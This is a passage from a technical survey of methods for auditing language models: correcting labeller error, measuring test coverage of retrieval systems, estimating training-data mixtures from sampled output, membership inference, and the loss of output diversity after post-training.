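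The difficulty is estimating f precisely enough. If people check 500 off-topic texts, the uncertainty in f alone gives the corrected share a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, on an estimate of 1%. Lee and colleagues' variance formula implies that reducing this to 0.1 points would require checking about 25,000 texts. For a rare topic, it takes less work to have people read every text the labeller flagged. In a sample of 10,000, that means reading about 288 texts, of which about 90 would be genuine. Dividing 90 by 0.9, to allow for the cases the labeller missed, gives 100 texts, or 1%, with a standard error of about 0.1 points. The auditor still needs an estimate of r, but about 100 known examples are enough.

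*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a model labels a daily sample of content. Dobi and colleagues tune their labelling prompts mainly to reduce false positives. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the observed share. In the example above, the false-positive rate is about 70% of the observed share. They also estimate error rates on texts drawn in the same way as the main sample, since a labeller may do worse on some kinds of content than on others.

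The formula can be unreliable when the observed share is very low or r is close to f. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar, with a false-positive rate of 3.2%. An observed share below 3.2% would give a negative corrected share, which the paper sets to zero. An auditor should read such a zero as "too rare to distinguish from labelling errors". *Catching One in Five* (2026) explains that no correction can recover the true share if the labeller never applies the label. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unstable when r − f is small. For instance, if r is 0.5 and f is 0.4, dividing by 0.1 multiplies any error in the observed share by ten.

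Labelling errors matter less in comparisons between two samples. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that if a labeller has the same error rates on both samples, the false-positive term cancels out, leaving the true difference multiplied by r − f. With the labeller above, a true gap of 5 points would appear as 4.4.

False positives can make an empty category look covered. If a labeller wrongly assigns 0.1% of texts to a category, about ten texts in a sample of 10,000 will be placed there even if none belong. Under a rule that requires only one text, the category would then count as reached. The auditor should set the minimum well above the expected number of false positives, or have a person confirm at least one text in each category that has few.

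### Regions of an embedding

An auditor who uses embeddings doesn't need to write a list of categories. The auditor measures how close two texts are, usually with the cosine similarity of their vectors (the lists of numbers that represent them), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. To measure coverage, the auditor also embeds a reference collection and checks how close the tests come to each part of it.

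Broestl, Struever and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems*, do this for systems that answer questions from a set of documents. Such a system splits the documents into short passages, or chunks, retrieves those closest to a question, and passes them to a model that writes the answer. The authors, who work at Boston Consulting Group, embed the chunks and the test questions together and discard questions that lie far from everything else. For each chunk they find the distance to the nearest remaining question:

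coverage = 1 − (1/n) Σ minⱼ d(cᵢ, qⱼ),

where n is the number of chunks, cᵢ is a chunk, qⱼ is a question, and d is 1 minus their cosine similarity. The result is the average similarity between a chunk and its nearest question. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that the questions test 70% of the documents.

In a trial on a real product's documentation, an algorithm grouped 415 chunks into five clusters. The 31 test questions had a coverage of 69.4%, with blind spots in four of the clusters. After a model wrote more questions about the neglected themes, coverage rose to 77.6% and every cluster had at least some associated questions, so an auditor who counted only clusters could report 100%. Some increase was expected, because adding a question can shorten the distance from a chunk to its nearest question but never lengthen it, so it is best to compare suites of the same size.

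Broestl and colleagues also offer a weighted version of the score, meant to give larger clusters more influence. It equals the basic score, because it multiplies each cluster's average by that cluster's share of the chunks and adds up the results. An auditor who wants to emphasise some content has to choose weights that differ from those shares.

### Why similarity needs a baseline

A second experiment shows that a raw similarity score means little without a baseline. Broestl and colleagues combined an investment fund's prospectus with an unrelated document about birds, and tested the mixture with five questions about the fund. The two clusters of fund material scored 86.5% and 87.4%. The bird cluster still scored 43.2%, so in this setup a score in the forties is what unrelated material gets. If the scores are rescaled so that 43.2% becomes 0% and 100% stays the same, the fund clusters score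 about 76% and 78%. Other embedding models and documents will have different baselines, so each audit has to measure its own.

Many measures also apply a threshold, counting a passage as covered if any test is close enough. Broestl and colleagues report useful distance thresholds from 0.15 to 0.8, depending on the use case and technical details. Researchers disagree about how to choose a threshold, and the size of the suite complicates the choice. If 1% of unrelated pairs of texts pass the threshold, and the pairs are independent, a passage that no test addresses has a 27% chance of being counted as covered by a suite of 31 tests. With 500 tests, the chance is 99%.

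The auditor should therefore set the baseline by comparing an unrelated suite of the same size and style with the same reference collection, using the same embedding model. The auditor can then choose a threshold at which only a few passages, perhaps 5%, count as covered by the unrelated suite. Testing this threshold on matching pairs chosen by people will show how many real matches it rejects.

A well-chosen threshold can't correct errors in the embedding. Broestl and colleagues caution that embeddings can mishandle negation and words with several meanings. A request for help detecting fraud could be embedded close to a request for help committing it, so a safety suite that contains only the first would appear to cover both.

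*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) avoids the threshold by counting a chunk as covered if the system retrieves it for at least one test question. In the paper's experiments, the system retrieved three chunks per question, so 31 questions could reach at most 93 chunks. Under those settings, the original suite for the product documentation would have scored at most 22%, compared with 69.4% by average similarity.

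Their measure also reveals gaps that ordinary scores miss. In one example, a system correctly answers a question about revenue growth, and the passages it retrieved fully support the answer. But if every question in the suite retrieves the same three chunks out of 100, the suite covers only 3% of the collection. In random suites of 50 questions or more, chunk coverage had an average correlation of 0.85 with the entropy of the retrieved chunks. This correlation does not show whether higher coverage leads to finding more faults.

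### Choosing the whole to be covered

The denominator of a coverage figure should come from outside the generator. Suppose an independent list contains 100 situations, and the generator lists 60 of them when prompted. If the tests reach 57 of those 60 and no others, their coverage is 95% on the generator's list but 57% on the independent one.

Even with an independent denominator, full coverage can be hard to reach. Kim and colleagues ran every question available for five collections of medical and financial documents and reached only 13% to 38% of the chunks. The lowest figure came from a collection of 13,444 chunks, where 3,454 questions led to 10,362 retrievals but only about 1,800 different chunks. Kim and colleagues measure progress against the number of chunks that the available questions can reach, so a suite that reaches half of that number in this collection has covered less than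 7% of its chunks. They note that some chunks contain boilerplate or material outside the system's purpose. An auditor may exclude these, but should do so before seeing the results and report coverage with and without them. Exclusions can change the score a great deal. In the bird experiment, overall coverage was 66.5%, and the cluster scores imply that nearly half of the chunks were about birds. Without those chunks, the same five questions would have scored about 87%.

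*Clotho* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) judges a set of tests against a large pool of inputs for one task with a fixed prompt, such as repairing broken JSON (a data format) or correcting misspelt words. The paper argues that a general-purpose model's pretraining corpus can't serve this purpose, because it is too large and varied for anyone to assess how well the tests cover it, and because what matters in practice is how the model performs on a specific task.

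Clotho maps these inputs using the target model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while reading a prompt. It takes the vector at the last word of the input, from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Clotho starts with about ten inputs that the model mostly handles correctly and fits a set of overlapping clusters to their vectors. It then selects more inputs for people to label. Half could belong to several clusters, and half lie far from everything labelled so far. After 500 labels, Clotho ranks the remaining inputs by how far they are from the regions where the model succeeds. It uses the effective number to determine whether the map should have more or fewer clusters.

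Yoon and colleagues tested this on eight tasks with three open-weight models. The 500 labelled inputs made up 5.4% of the pool on average. A randomly chosen failing input ranked riskier than a randomly chosen passing one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rankings also carried over to commercial models whose hidden states are not available. The first 100 inputs contained 42.5 failures on average, compared with 18.7 in a random selection.

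Clotho is therefore useful for choosing which tests to run first, but it doesn't produce a coverage percentage, and it needs a new map for each task. On the spelling task, passing and failing inputs separated less than half as well when the researchers plotted them on a map built from news classification. All eight tasks have clear right answers, which many safety tests lack. The argument against using the corpus applies to judging a test suite. If an auditor wants to know what a model's training data contained, the corpus is still the right thing to measure a sample against, however hard it is to observe.

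The measures differ in what they treat as the whole, and so in what a perfect score would still leave out.

| Measure | Whole to be covered | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 108 pairings of harm and attack strategy | Harms and strategies missing from the grid |
| Broestl and colleagues | Chunks of a document collection | Questions that users ask but the documents don't answer |
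| Kim and colleagues | Chunks of a document collection | The same questions, and errors in writing the answer |
| Yoon and colleagues | A pool of inputs for one task (ranked, with no coverage score) | Other tasks, and inputs missing from the pool |

A document collection is a convenient denominator because it exists before anyone writes a test. For a general-purpose model, the auditor has to assemble something similar from sources such as laws, incident reports, professional guidelines, records of real requests and possibly web searches. Wright and colleagues used the top 40 Google results for each topic as a reference, and all 27 systems produced a narrower range of claims than those pages did. An auditor who listed claims from the systems' answers alone would therefore have started with a narrower range than a simple search provides.

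## Checking generated text against a known training corpus

Llama's outputs contained far less mathematics and code than Meta's published breakdown, but post-training, the openings and the units could each explain part of that gap. A cleaner test uses a base model whose developers have published the corpus or its composition. The auditor generates text from the model, estimates the topic shares, and compares them with the true ones. If the method fails this test, the auditor has no reason to trust it on a model with a secret corpus. If it works, the auditor can use the remaining errors to estimate how wide a margin to put on estimates for a secret corpus.

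### An early test on MAP-NEO

Liang and colleagues ran this test in September 2024 on MAP-NEO 7B, a base model with well-documented training data. They sampled 100,000 texts from the start-of-text token at temperature 1 without truncation. To sort the texts, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 10,000 training documents from each category, producing a classifier that was over 90% accurate.

The estimated shares were close to the true ones for web crawl and code, which make up much of the corpus, but not for the other categories. Liang and colleagues blame the classifier and the lack of a system for cleaning generated text. Even if the classifier is 90% accurate, misclassified web pages can outnumber the texts that belong in a small category. One text in the paper mixes HTML tags, image links and forum comments, and it is hard to say which category is right.

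### The derivation behind the method

Liang and colleagues intended to adjust the generated shares before reporting them as training shares. Their derivation starts by equating γᵢ, the share of generated text in domain i, with the average probability of the texts in that domain, and then with an exponential of their average loss:

γᵢ = E[P(y)] = exp(−E[loss(y)]).

It then brings in a "data mixing law" from earlier research, which predicts the average loss in a domain from the training shares α₁, α₂ and so on:

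E[loss(y)] ≈ cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼαⱼ).

One could solve for the training shares if the constants c, k and t were known. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes this combination as a way to recover a hidden mixture.

The first equation is wrong in two places. A domain's share of the output is the sum of the probabilities of its texts, but the derivation uses their average. For example, suppose a model can write only 51 texts, one with probability 0.5 and fifty with probability 0.01 each. If the single text forms one domain and the fifty form another, each domain accounts for half the output. But the average probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, so the formula would make the first domain fifty times as common as the second.

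The other mistake is to treat the mean of an exponential as the exponential of the mean. For two equally common texts with probabilities 0.1 and 0.001, the mean probability is about 0.05, but taking the exponential of the negative average loss gives 0.01. The two results are equal only when every text has the same probability.

The problem is much worse for real documents. At a loss of 2.5 per token, a 500-token document has a total loss of 1,250, and exp(−1,250) has more than 500 zeros after the decimal point. The formula would therefore give every domain a share of almost zero. For a domain to get a share of 50%, its documents would need an average total loss of 0.69, which a few ordinary words exceed.

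The MAP-NEO experiment did not use the faulty step, because nobody had estimated the constants for that model. Liang and colleagues instead compared the raw shares, assuming that more training data from a domain lowers the loss there. This justification is weak, since loss also depends on how predictable a domain's text is. A better reason to count outputs directly is that a perfectly fitted model would generate each kind of document as often as it occurs in the corpus.

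### Documents and tokens

Developers usually report a corpus's composition by tokens, but sampling from the start-of-text token measures it by documents. Suppose books make up 10% of a corpus's tokens and web pages the other 90%, and each book has 100,000 tokens and each page 1,000. Every million tokens then contain one book and 900 pages, so books are about 0.1% of the documents. Even a model that matched the corpus's distribution perfectly would start a book in only about 111 of 100,000 texts. An auditor who compared that 0.1% with the published 10% would wrongly conclude that the model's output greatly underrepresents books.

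To convert document shares into token shares, the auditor multiplies each share by the average document length in that domain and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The lengths must come from outside the sample, because a token limit cuts long texts short. The conversion also magnifies labelling errors. If the classifier in this example mislabels one web page in a thousand as a book, the converted share of books rises from 10% to about 17%.

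Differences in document length may explain some of the errors on MAP-NEO, but this is an inference. Liang and colleagues' procedure includes no conversion, and misclassified texts could have produced similar errors.

The choice of opening can also affect whether a sample reflects shares of documents or shares of tokens. The start-of-text token prompts the model to begin a document, but a phrase like "Actually," can occur anywhere, and a book has far more places for it than a web page does. A sample generated from such phrases may therefore be closer to token shares. An auditor can test this on an open model by using each kind of opening to estimate the share of books and comparing the results.

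### Ten models with published mixtures

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, compared estimated and published domain shares for ten models. They trained a small classifier on 5,000 reference documents per domain and measured how often it confused each domain with the others. They then sampled the target model with neutral prompts, classified the output, and solved for the mixture of domains that best fit the classifier's results. This extends the correction for labelling errors to many categories. The method assumes that the model's code resembles real code and its encyclopedia articles resemble real ones, even if the model writes them in different proportions.

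Their main score is the overlap between the two mixtures,

overlap = 1 − ½ Σ |true share − estimated share|,

which is 100% for a perfect estimate. With six broad domains (web, GitHub, Wikipedia, books, arXiv papers and Stack Exchange), the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 scored 95.1% and OLMo-1B scored 94.5%. Correcting for the classifier's confusions added less than two points on the general-purpose models, so most of the agreement was already there in the raw counts.

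These scores are less impressive given that an auditor could also get a high overlap by guessing, without ever sampling the model. The web dominates most training corpora, so the auditor could copy the data mix that Meta published for Llama 1 or simply answer "100% web".

| Model | Luo and colleagues' estimate | Llama 1's recipe, copied | "100% web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.5% | 90.7% | 81.1% |
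| OLMo-2 | 89.2% | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| OLMo-3 | 86.4% | 89.2% | 76.9% |
| Amber | 78.9% | 81.2% | 68.5% |

Sampling did better than the copied recipe on two of these models and worse on the other two. For OLMo-2, whose corpus is 95.5% web text, the crudest guess did best of the three. An auditor should always report such a score alongside the score of an uninformed guess.

The errors in small domains are also much larger than the overlap suggests. ArXiv papers supplied 2.30% of OLMo-1B's data and 0.82% of OLMo-3's, but the estimate was 0.09% for both. An auditor couldn't fix this with a single correction factor, because the estimate would need to be multiplied by about 26 for OLMo-1B and about 9 for OLMo-3. The estimate for Wikipedia in OLMo-3 was too high, at 8.3% against a true share of 0.04%.

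Document length does not explain this pattern. Stack Exchange posts are short, so counting documents should inflate their share, yet the estimate for Llama 1 was 0.06% when the true share was 2.49%. Perhaps few of the neutral prompts resemble the start of such a post. The estimates for books are consistent with the idea that ordinary phrases sample tokens better in one model than in another. The estimate for the smaller Llama 1 was 4.47%, close to the true 4.48%, but for OLMo-3 it was 3.4% when the true share was 12.6%.

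Finer categories gave worse results. For models trained on the Pile, a public collection that Luo and colleagues divided into 17 domains, the overlap was between 62% and 66%. Biomedical papers from PubMed Central made up 16.7% of Pythia-2.8B's training data but were estimated at 3.4%, and court documents made up 7.1% but were estimated at 1.2%. Descriptions of research grants from the US National Institutes of Health were overestimated, at 6.0% instead of 0.35%.

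StarCoder, a model trained on code, had the lowest overlap, at 30%, across 87 programming languages. Java made up 13.0% of its training data and JavaScript 9.7%, but the method estimated both at zero. It estimated Python at 27.0%, when the actual share was 9.1%. The estimates don't show whether StarCoder generated hardly any Java or the method attributed its Java to other languages. Either way, an auditor who trusted the zero would have missed the largest language in the corpus.

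A classifier can only tell domains apart by their text, so it can't separate categories that differ only in how the developer obtained the files. C4, for example, is a filtered subset of Common Crawl, and when Luo and colleagues treated the two as different domains, the overlap for Llama 1 dropped from 95% to 42%.

### Choosing the procedure before seeing the answer

The overlap varied widely with prompt style, and no style was best for every model. Expository prompts gave an overlap of 91.5% on Amber but 22.7% on OLMo-1B. On Amber, conversational prompts gave 92.4% and neutral prompts 78.9%. Luo and colleagues chose neutral prompts because these did best or nearly best on most models, but they could see the true mixtures when choosing. Auditors of a closed model can't see them, so they should treat the spread between styles as part of the uncertainty.

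One safeguard is to fix the prompts, settings, categories and classifier on some open models and then run them unchanged on another. Luo and colleagues fixed theirs on earlier OLMo releases, then tested them on OLMo-3 and scored 86.4%. The errors on such a held-out model are the best available guide to the errors on a model whose training data is secret, and the auditor should apply them category by category. For OLMo-3 they were about nine percentage points for books, eight for Wikipedia and one and a half for the web.

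A second safeguard is to vary the training mixture. Luo and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models on different proportions of the same seven domains. The overlap was 87.5% for a mostly web corpus, 75.6% for a balanced one and 50.2% for one that was 70% books. On the balanced corpus, an auditor who guessed equal shares would have scored higher, at 82.9%. Luo and colleagues attribute the poor result on books to overlapping domains. Document length could also have contributed, but the experiment does not separate the two causes.

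The method did better at tracking changes. In three more GPT-2 models, toxic text replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the training tokens, and the estimates were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. All three were two to three percentage points too high, so the differences between models were nearly right, even though the first estimate was more than 50% above the true value. An auditor could use such estimates to decide which of several versions of a model to examine first, provided the versions were trained similarly.

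All these models had published training mixtures, so they may not be representative of other models. Luo and colleagues also warn that the method may fail after extensive post-training.

### Rare sentences and malformed text

A model can write the right amount of legal text and still misjudge which legal sentences are likely. Measuring this error requires the true probability of each sentence, which nobody knows for English. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got round this by creating artificial languages. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and treated its output, sampled at temperature 0.85, as the language to be learned. Because they had the model that generated the sentences, they could calculate the exact probability of each one.

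They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others. For a sentence x, the error is

error(x) = log q(x) − log p(x),

where p is the true probability and q the new model's. A negative error is an underestimate, and with natural logarithms an error of −3 means that the model considers the sentence about twenty times less likely than it is.

The models underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and the error was larger for rare sentences. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because the average error in log probability over sentences from the language equals −KL(p ‖ q), which is negative for any imperfect model. The larger error on rare sentences is more informative, although sentence length may explain part of it, since long sentences are less probable and accumulate errors over more tokens.

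When LeBrun and colleagues continued training the models on fresh sentences, up to a total of 30 million, the errors shrank at first and then levelled off. Overestimates of common sentences did not account for the lost probability.

LeBrun and colleagues looked for the missing probability by altering each test sentence up to 30 times, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a token at random. This produced 15 million sequences. The model's estimates were about right after a few changes and too high after more, so probability had shifted from rare valid sentences to malformed ones.

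The main consequence for an auditor is that a sample will contain less unusual but sensible text than the corpus, and more garbled text. The jumbled sample from MAP-NEO fits this description. The effect on topic shares is harder to predict, because a garbled sentence about law may still count as law. The experiments used small models on single sentences, and LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial languages probably have less structure than real ones.

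### Less variety than the training data

The result on artificial languages doesn't show how generated text compares with a real corpus. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) took short prefixes from the training data of OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo and had each model continue them. They then compared the diversity of these continuations with that of the continuations in the corpus. Their measure is an effective number of distinguishable continuations, adjusted for the variety already present in the prefixes, and it treats continuations as different to the extent that their embeddings differ.

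| Model | Training data | Temperature 1, no truncation | Top-p 0.9 | Always the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 287 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 232 | 176 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 230 | 179 |

With 20,000 prefixes per model, even unrestricted sampling gave 8% to 12% less variety than the corpus. Top-p sampling at 0.9 widened the gap to 11% to 15%. The ordering was the same in larger models of up to 7 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with the number of samples, because new continuations kept appearing faster in the corpus than in the models' outputs. A small calibration sample can therefore make a model look closer to its corpus than it is.

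The gap in variety between generated text and the corpus was smaller with a longer prefix. With unrestricted sampling, GPT-Neo's output was about 11% less varied than the corpus when 8 tokens of context preceded a 64-token continuation. The gap was less than 2% when 32 tokens preceded a 16-token continuation. Neutral openings are very short, so they are closer to the 8-token case, where the gap was larger.

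These results seem to conflict with Cao and colleagues' finding that generated text becomes more random than human text as it gets longer, but the studies measure different things. Each next token can be less predictable even when a model's continuations are closer to each other in meaning. This is one possible explanation, which an auditor could test by applying both measures to the same texts.

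Wu and Farnia also describe a partial remedy: generating ten continuations for each prefix and giving more weight to the unusual ones. In their test, this raised the effective number by about 3%. The method can only reweight text the model has already generated, so it would not help with a subject the model never produced.

Auditors can also check individual features instead of overall variety. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares the rates of 24 features in a model's outputs with their rates in 100,000 documents from its corpus, and treats a difference of more than 10% as significant. But for a feature with a corpus rate of 0.01%, the paper allows a standard error of up to 0.0032%, nearly a third of the rate, so a 10% difference could easily be chance. The model also generated these outputs at temperature 0.7, which alone could make a feature rarer.

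Open post-training data allow a similar check. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), a study of repetitive stories, found that only 3,053 of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data (3.8%) contained the stock vocabulary that the model uses in its own stories. The data also included many stories with adult content, which OLMo 3 seldom writes. An auditor who judged the training stories by the model's own would have been wrong about both their style and their content.

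### What one output can prove

A single output can sometimes show that a particular text was in the corpus, and the best evidence is a long word-for-word match. Wu and Farnia cite work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that got language models to reproduce memorised training text. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) cites other studies that obtained excerpts from copyrighted books and personal emails.

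With an open corpus, an auditor can sample many texts from the model, search them for runs of perhaps 50 tokens that also occur in the corpus, and remove duplicates. Fifty tokens of ordinary prose would hardly ever match by accident, because at an average loss of 2.5 nats per token, the chance of generating a given 50-token sequence is about 10⁻⁵⁴. But software licences, prayers and legal notices are so predictable that this calculation does not apply to them.

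A control helps separate memorised text from common phrases. The auditor runs the same search on an equally large collection of similar documents that the developer held back from training. If 3% of outputs match the training documents and 2.5% match the held-back ones, most of the matches are probably stock phrases or quotations that occur in both. The comparison is fair only if the two collections have similar amounts of duplicated text.

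If the corpus is secret, the auditor can only search public sources. After finding a match, the auditor must also check that the source is older than the model and that the passage didn't come from the prompt or a web search. Even a convincing match doesn't show which file in the corpus contained the passage. A sentence from a novel, for example, could have come from a review, a quotation site or another model's output.

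Auditors also can't use matches to estimate what proportion of the training data each kind of text makes up. Models are more likely to reproduce text that occurred many times in training, so one heavily copied legal notice could produce more matches than a million different court rulings. The number of distinct matches is a minimum for what the model can reproduce, and generating more texts or using other prompts may raise it.

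Most generated text matches nothing in the training corpus, and one should expect this even of a perfect model. LeBrun and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a park pond full of Diet Coke. Probably nobody had written it before, but a good model of English should still give it a much higher probability than a string of random words. New sentences keep appearing however much text one collects, so a generated paragraph can be plausible without having been in the corpus.

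### Testing for a particular document

An auditor who already has a document can test whether it was in the training data without waiting for the model to reproduce it. In this test, called membership inference, the auditor gives the model the text and looks at the probability it assigns to each token. An experiment by LeBrun and colleagues illustrates the signal such tests rely on. After about five passes over the data, their model estimated the probabilities of training sentences almost exactly, but it still underestimated those of unseen sentences from the same language.

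Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, developed an early audit for people who wanted to know whether a company had trained a model on their writing. The only output it needs from the company's model is the rank of each word among the model's predictions. The auditor trains several similar models on other data, then uses their rankings to train a classifier to recognise when a user's text was in the training set. Rare words were the most informative, because the models ranked them much higher in contexts seen during training.

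Song and Shmatikov measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Their AUC stayed close to 0.9 for a word-prediction model trained on more than 4,000 users, but the models were small and trained on little text by present standards.

Shi and colleagues adapted the idea to large models, which are often trained on each document only once. Their method, Min-K% Prob, averages the log probabilities of the least likely 20% of tokens in a document. A document from the training data should contain fewer very unlikely tokens. On a test set of Wikipedia pages about events, the method's AUC averaged 0.72 across five models.

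In that test set, the member pages date from before 2017, and the non-members describe events from 2023 onwards. The model may assign a lower probability to text about a recent event simply because the event is recent, so a high score could reflect a document's age rather than its presence in the corpus. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, also tested the method on arXiv papers from the Pile, where members and non-members come from different splits of one collection. The AUC was only 0.54 on Pythia-6.9B, compared with 0.67 for the smaller Pythia-2.8B on the original Wikipedia pages. The kind and length of text also differ, so date may not be the whole explanation.

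The same problem affects a result about GPT-3. Shi and colleagues set a threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 first published in 2023, then applied it to excerpts from 100 copyrighted books. In nearly 90% of the books, the method flagged more than half the excerpts. This is consistent with GPT-3 having been trained on those books, but a control group of older books known to be missing from the corpus would have made the evidence much stronger.

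Niu and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026, puts limits on such errors. It divides a document into chunks, combines several measures for each chunk, and merges the results into one score in a way that lets a few revealing passages count heavily. It then ranks the document among others that the auditor knows were not used in training:

p = (1 + number of known non-members scoring at least as high) / (number of known non-members + 1).

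If a document was not in training and is otherwise comparable to the non-members (documents known not to be in the training data), its p-value will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. The number of non-members limits how small the p-value can be. To flag a single document out of 100 while keeping the expected share of false accusations at or below 10%, the framework requires a p-value of 0.001 or less, which takes at least 999 non-members.

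On the arXiv papers, the framework had an AUC of 0.76. When Niu and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of non-members, it flagged 15.6% of members. At that threshold, the share of flagged papers that are members depends on how common members are among the papers tested. About 63% of flagged papers would be members if one in ten of the tested papers was in the corpus, but only about 14% would be if one in a hundred was. An unflagged paper may still have been in the corpus, since the test misses about 84% of members.

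Testing a whole collection is more reliable. The framework compares the scores of all the documents with those of the known non-members, which combines weak evidence from many papers. When half the papers in a collection were members, it detected a difference in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100. However, it identified fewer than 10% of the members in those collections. A publisher could therefore have good evidence that a developer used its journals without knowing which articles were used.

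Detection was easier for data used in fine-tuning. The AUC was 0.97 for a Llama model fine-tuned with two passes over a set of medical questions and answers. In collections where half the records came from the fine-tuning data, the framework identified about three quarters of those records. Niu and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure may explain the difference.

These tests require token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full. They also require some documents that the auditor already knows to be in or out of the training data. Adding up their results is also a poor way to estimate the mixture of a corpus. Luo and colleagues tried eleven such methods on OLMo-1B, and the best had an overlap of 48%, about half that of their own approach.

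The known non-members are the hardest part to get right. Niu and colleagues suggest using texts published after the model's release, which certainly were not in its corpus. But they also warn that differences in date, topic or source can change the scores even if the model never trained on the documents. In their medical test, when few records were members, a set of non-members with too many long answers pushed the share of false accusations above the 10% limit. On an open model, an auditor can measure the effect of date by running the test twice, once with new documents as the non-members and once with held-back documents of the same age as the members.

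## How post-training narrows what a model says

Most of the checks against known corpora used base models, but auditors usually have to examine assistants. Post-training can lead an assistant to give the same answer almost every time, even where its corpus contained many different answers. The others remain possible but become rare, so how often an assistant gives an answer is poor evidence of how common that answer was in the corpus.

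### How preference training concentrates answers

In one common kind of post-training, people choose between pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. The developer then trains the assistant to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the distribution that best balances the two:

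new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β),

where y is an answer, r(y) is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the starting model gives the second one 1% of the time. If the second answer's reward is higher by 5β, its weight grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and its share rises to 60%. The formula never reduces an answer's probability to exactly zero, but it can reverse which answer is more common.

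Preference training can narrow the output even when all the answers are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that sounds familiar. They model the reward as an answer's usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. With this reward, the formula raises each old probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β. If several answers are equally useful, usefulness cancels out and only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. With γ = 3, for example, the probabilities of four such answers would change as follows.

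| Answer | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80.4% |
| B | 30% | 17.4% |
| C | 15% | 2.2% |
| D | 5% | 0.08% |

Before training, an auditor would need about 60 samples for a 95% chance of seeing answer D. Afterwards, the auditor would need about 3,700.

An auditor who knew γ could recover the old shares by raising the new ones to the power 1/γ and rescaling. But real answers also differ in usefulness, and an outsider knows neither the rewards nor β. Many combinations of old shares and rewards would produce the same output.

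To test for the preference, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. Part of α may reflect real quality, because equally correct answers can still differ in clarity. The formula also describes the best possible result of training, and a developer may stop well short of that.

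### Comparisons with human writing

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) made an early comparison of model output with human text in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*. They took ten Goodreads reviews of each of 742 books and had models write up to ten reviews of the same books. A classifier marked each review as positive or negative. They then counted the books whose share of positive reviews was above 0.95, which with ten reviews or fewer means that every review was positive.

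| Source of the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, tuned on example dialogues | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, also trained on preferences | 82.1% |

The figure was 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Llama 2 base model's reviews were close to the human ones, so most of the shift in Llama 2 Chat came from post-training. An auditor who used Llama 2 Chat to estimate the tone of the corpus would have concluded that it contained almost no negative book reviews.

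The comparison has some weaknesses. Wu and colleagues thought the models had very likely trained on Goodreads reviews but could not confirm it. They also discarded generated reviews that another model scored as too improbable, which may have removed some unusual but sensible ones. Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat differ in training data as well as training method, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

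Changing the prompt or the temperature helped only partly. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat to write as one of ten named people, the share of books with only positive reviews fell from 82.1% to 58.1%. Raising the temperature made the text less coherent. At temperature 1 without truncation, 99.8% of Llama 2 Chat's reviews passed the coherence test, but at 1.5 only 51% did.

For the study's other task, programming, Wu and colleagues compared correct human solutions to 100 easy competition problems with correct solutions by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models' solutions used a narrower range of algorithms, and a plagiarism detector found heavy overlap among them but none among the human solutions. However, the models were more than twice as likely as the human programmers to get a problem right, and their code ran faster. Some of the lost variety was wrong or slow programs, which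 developers want to remove.

### Where in training the variety disappears

The developers of Olmo 3 released a version of the model from each stage of training, so Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could trace the loss of diversity stage by stage in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. "Think" is the version that reasons before it answers, and "Instruct" answers directly. The first three columns of figures give the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

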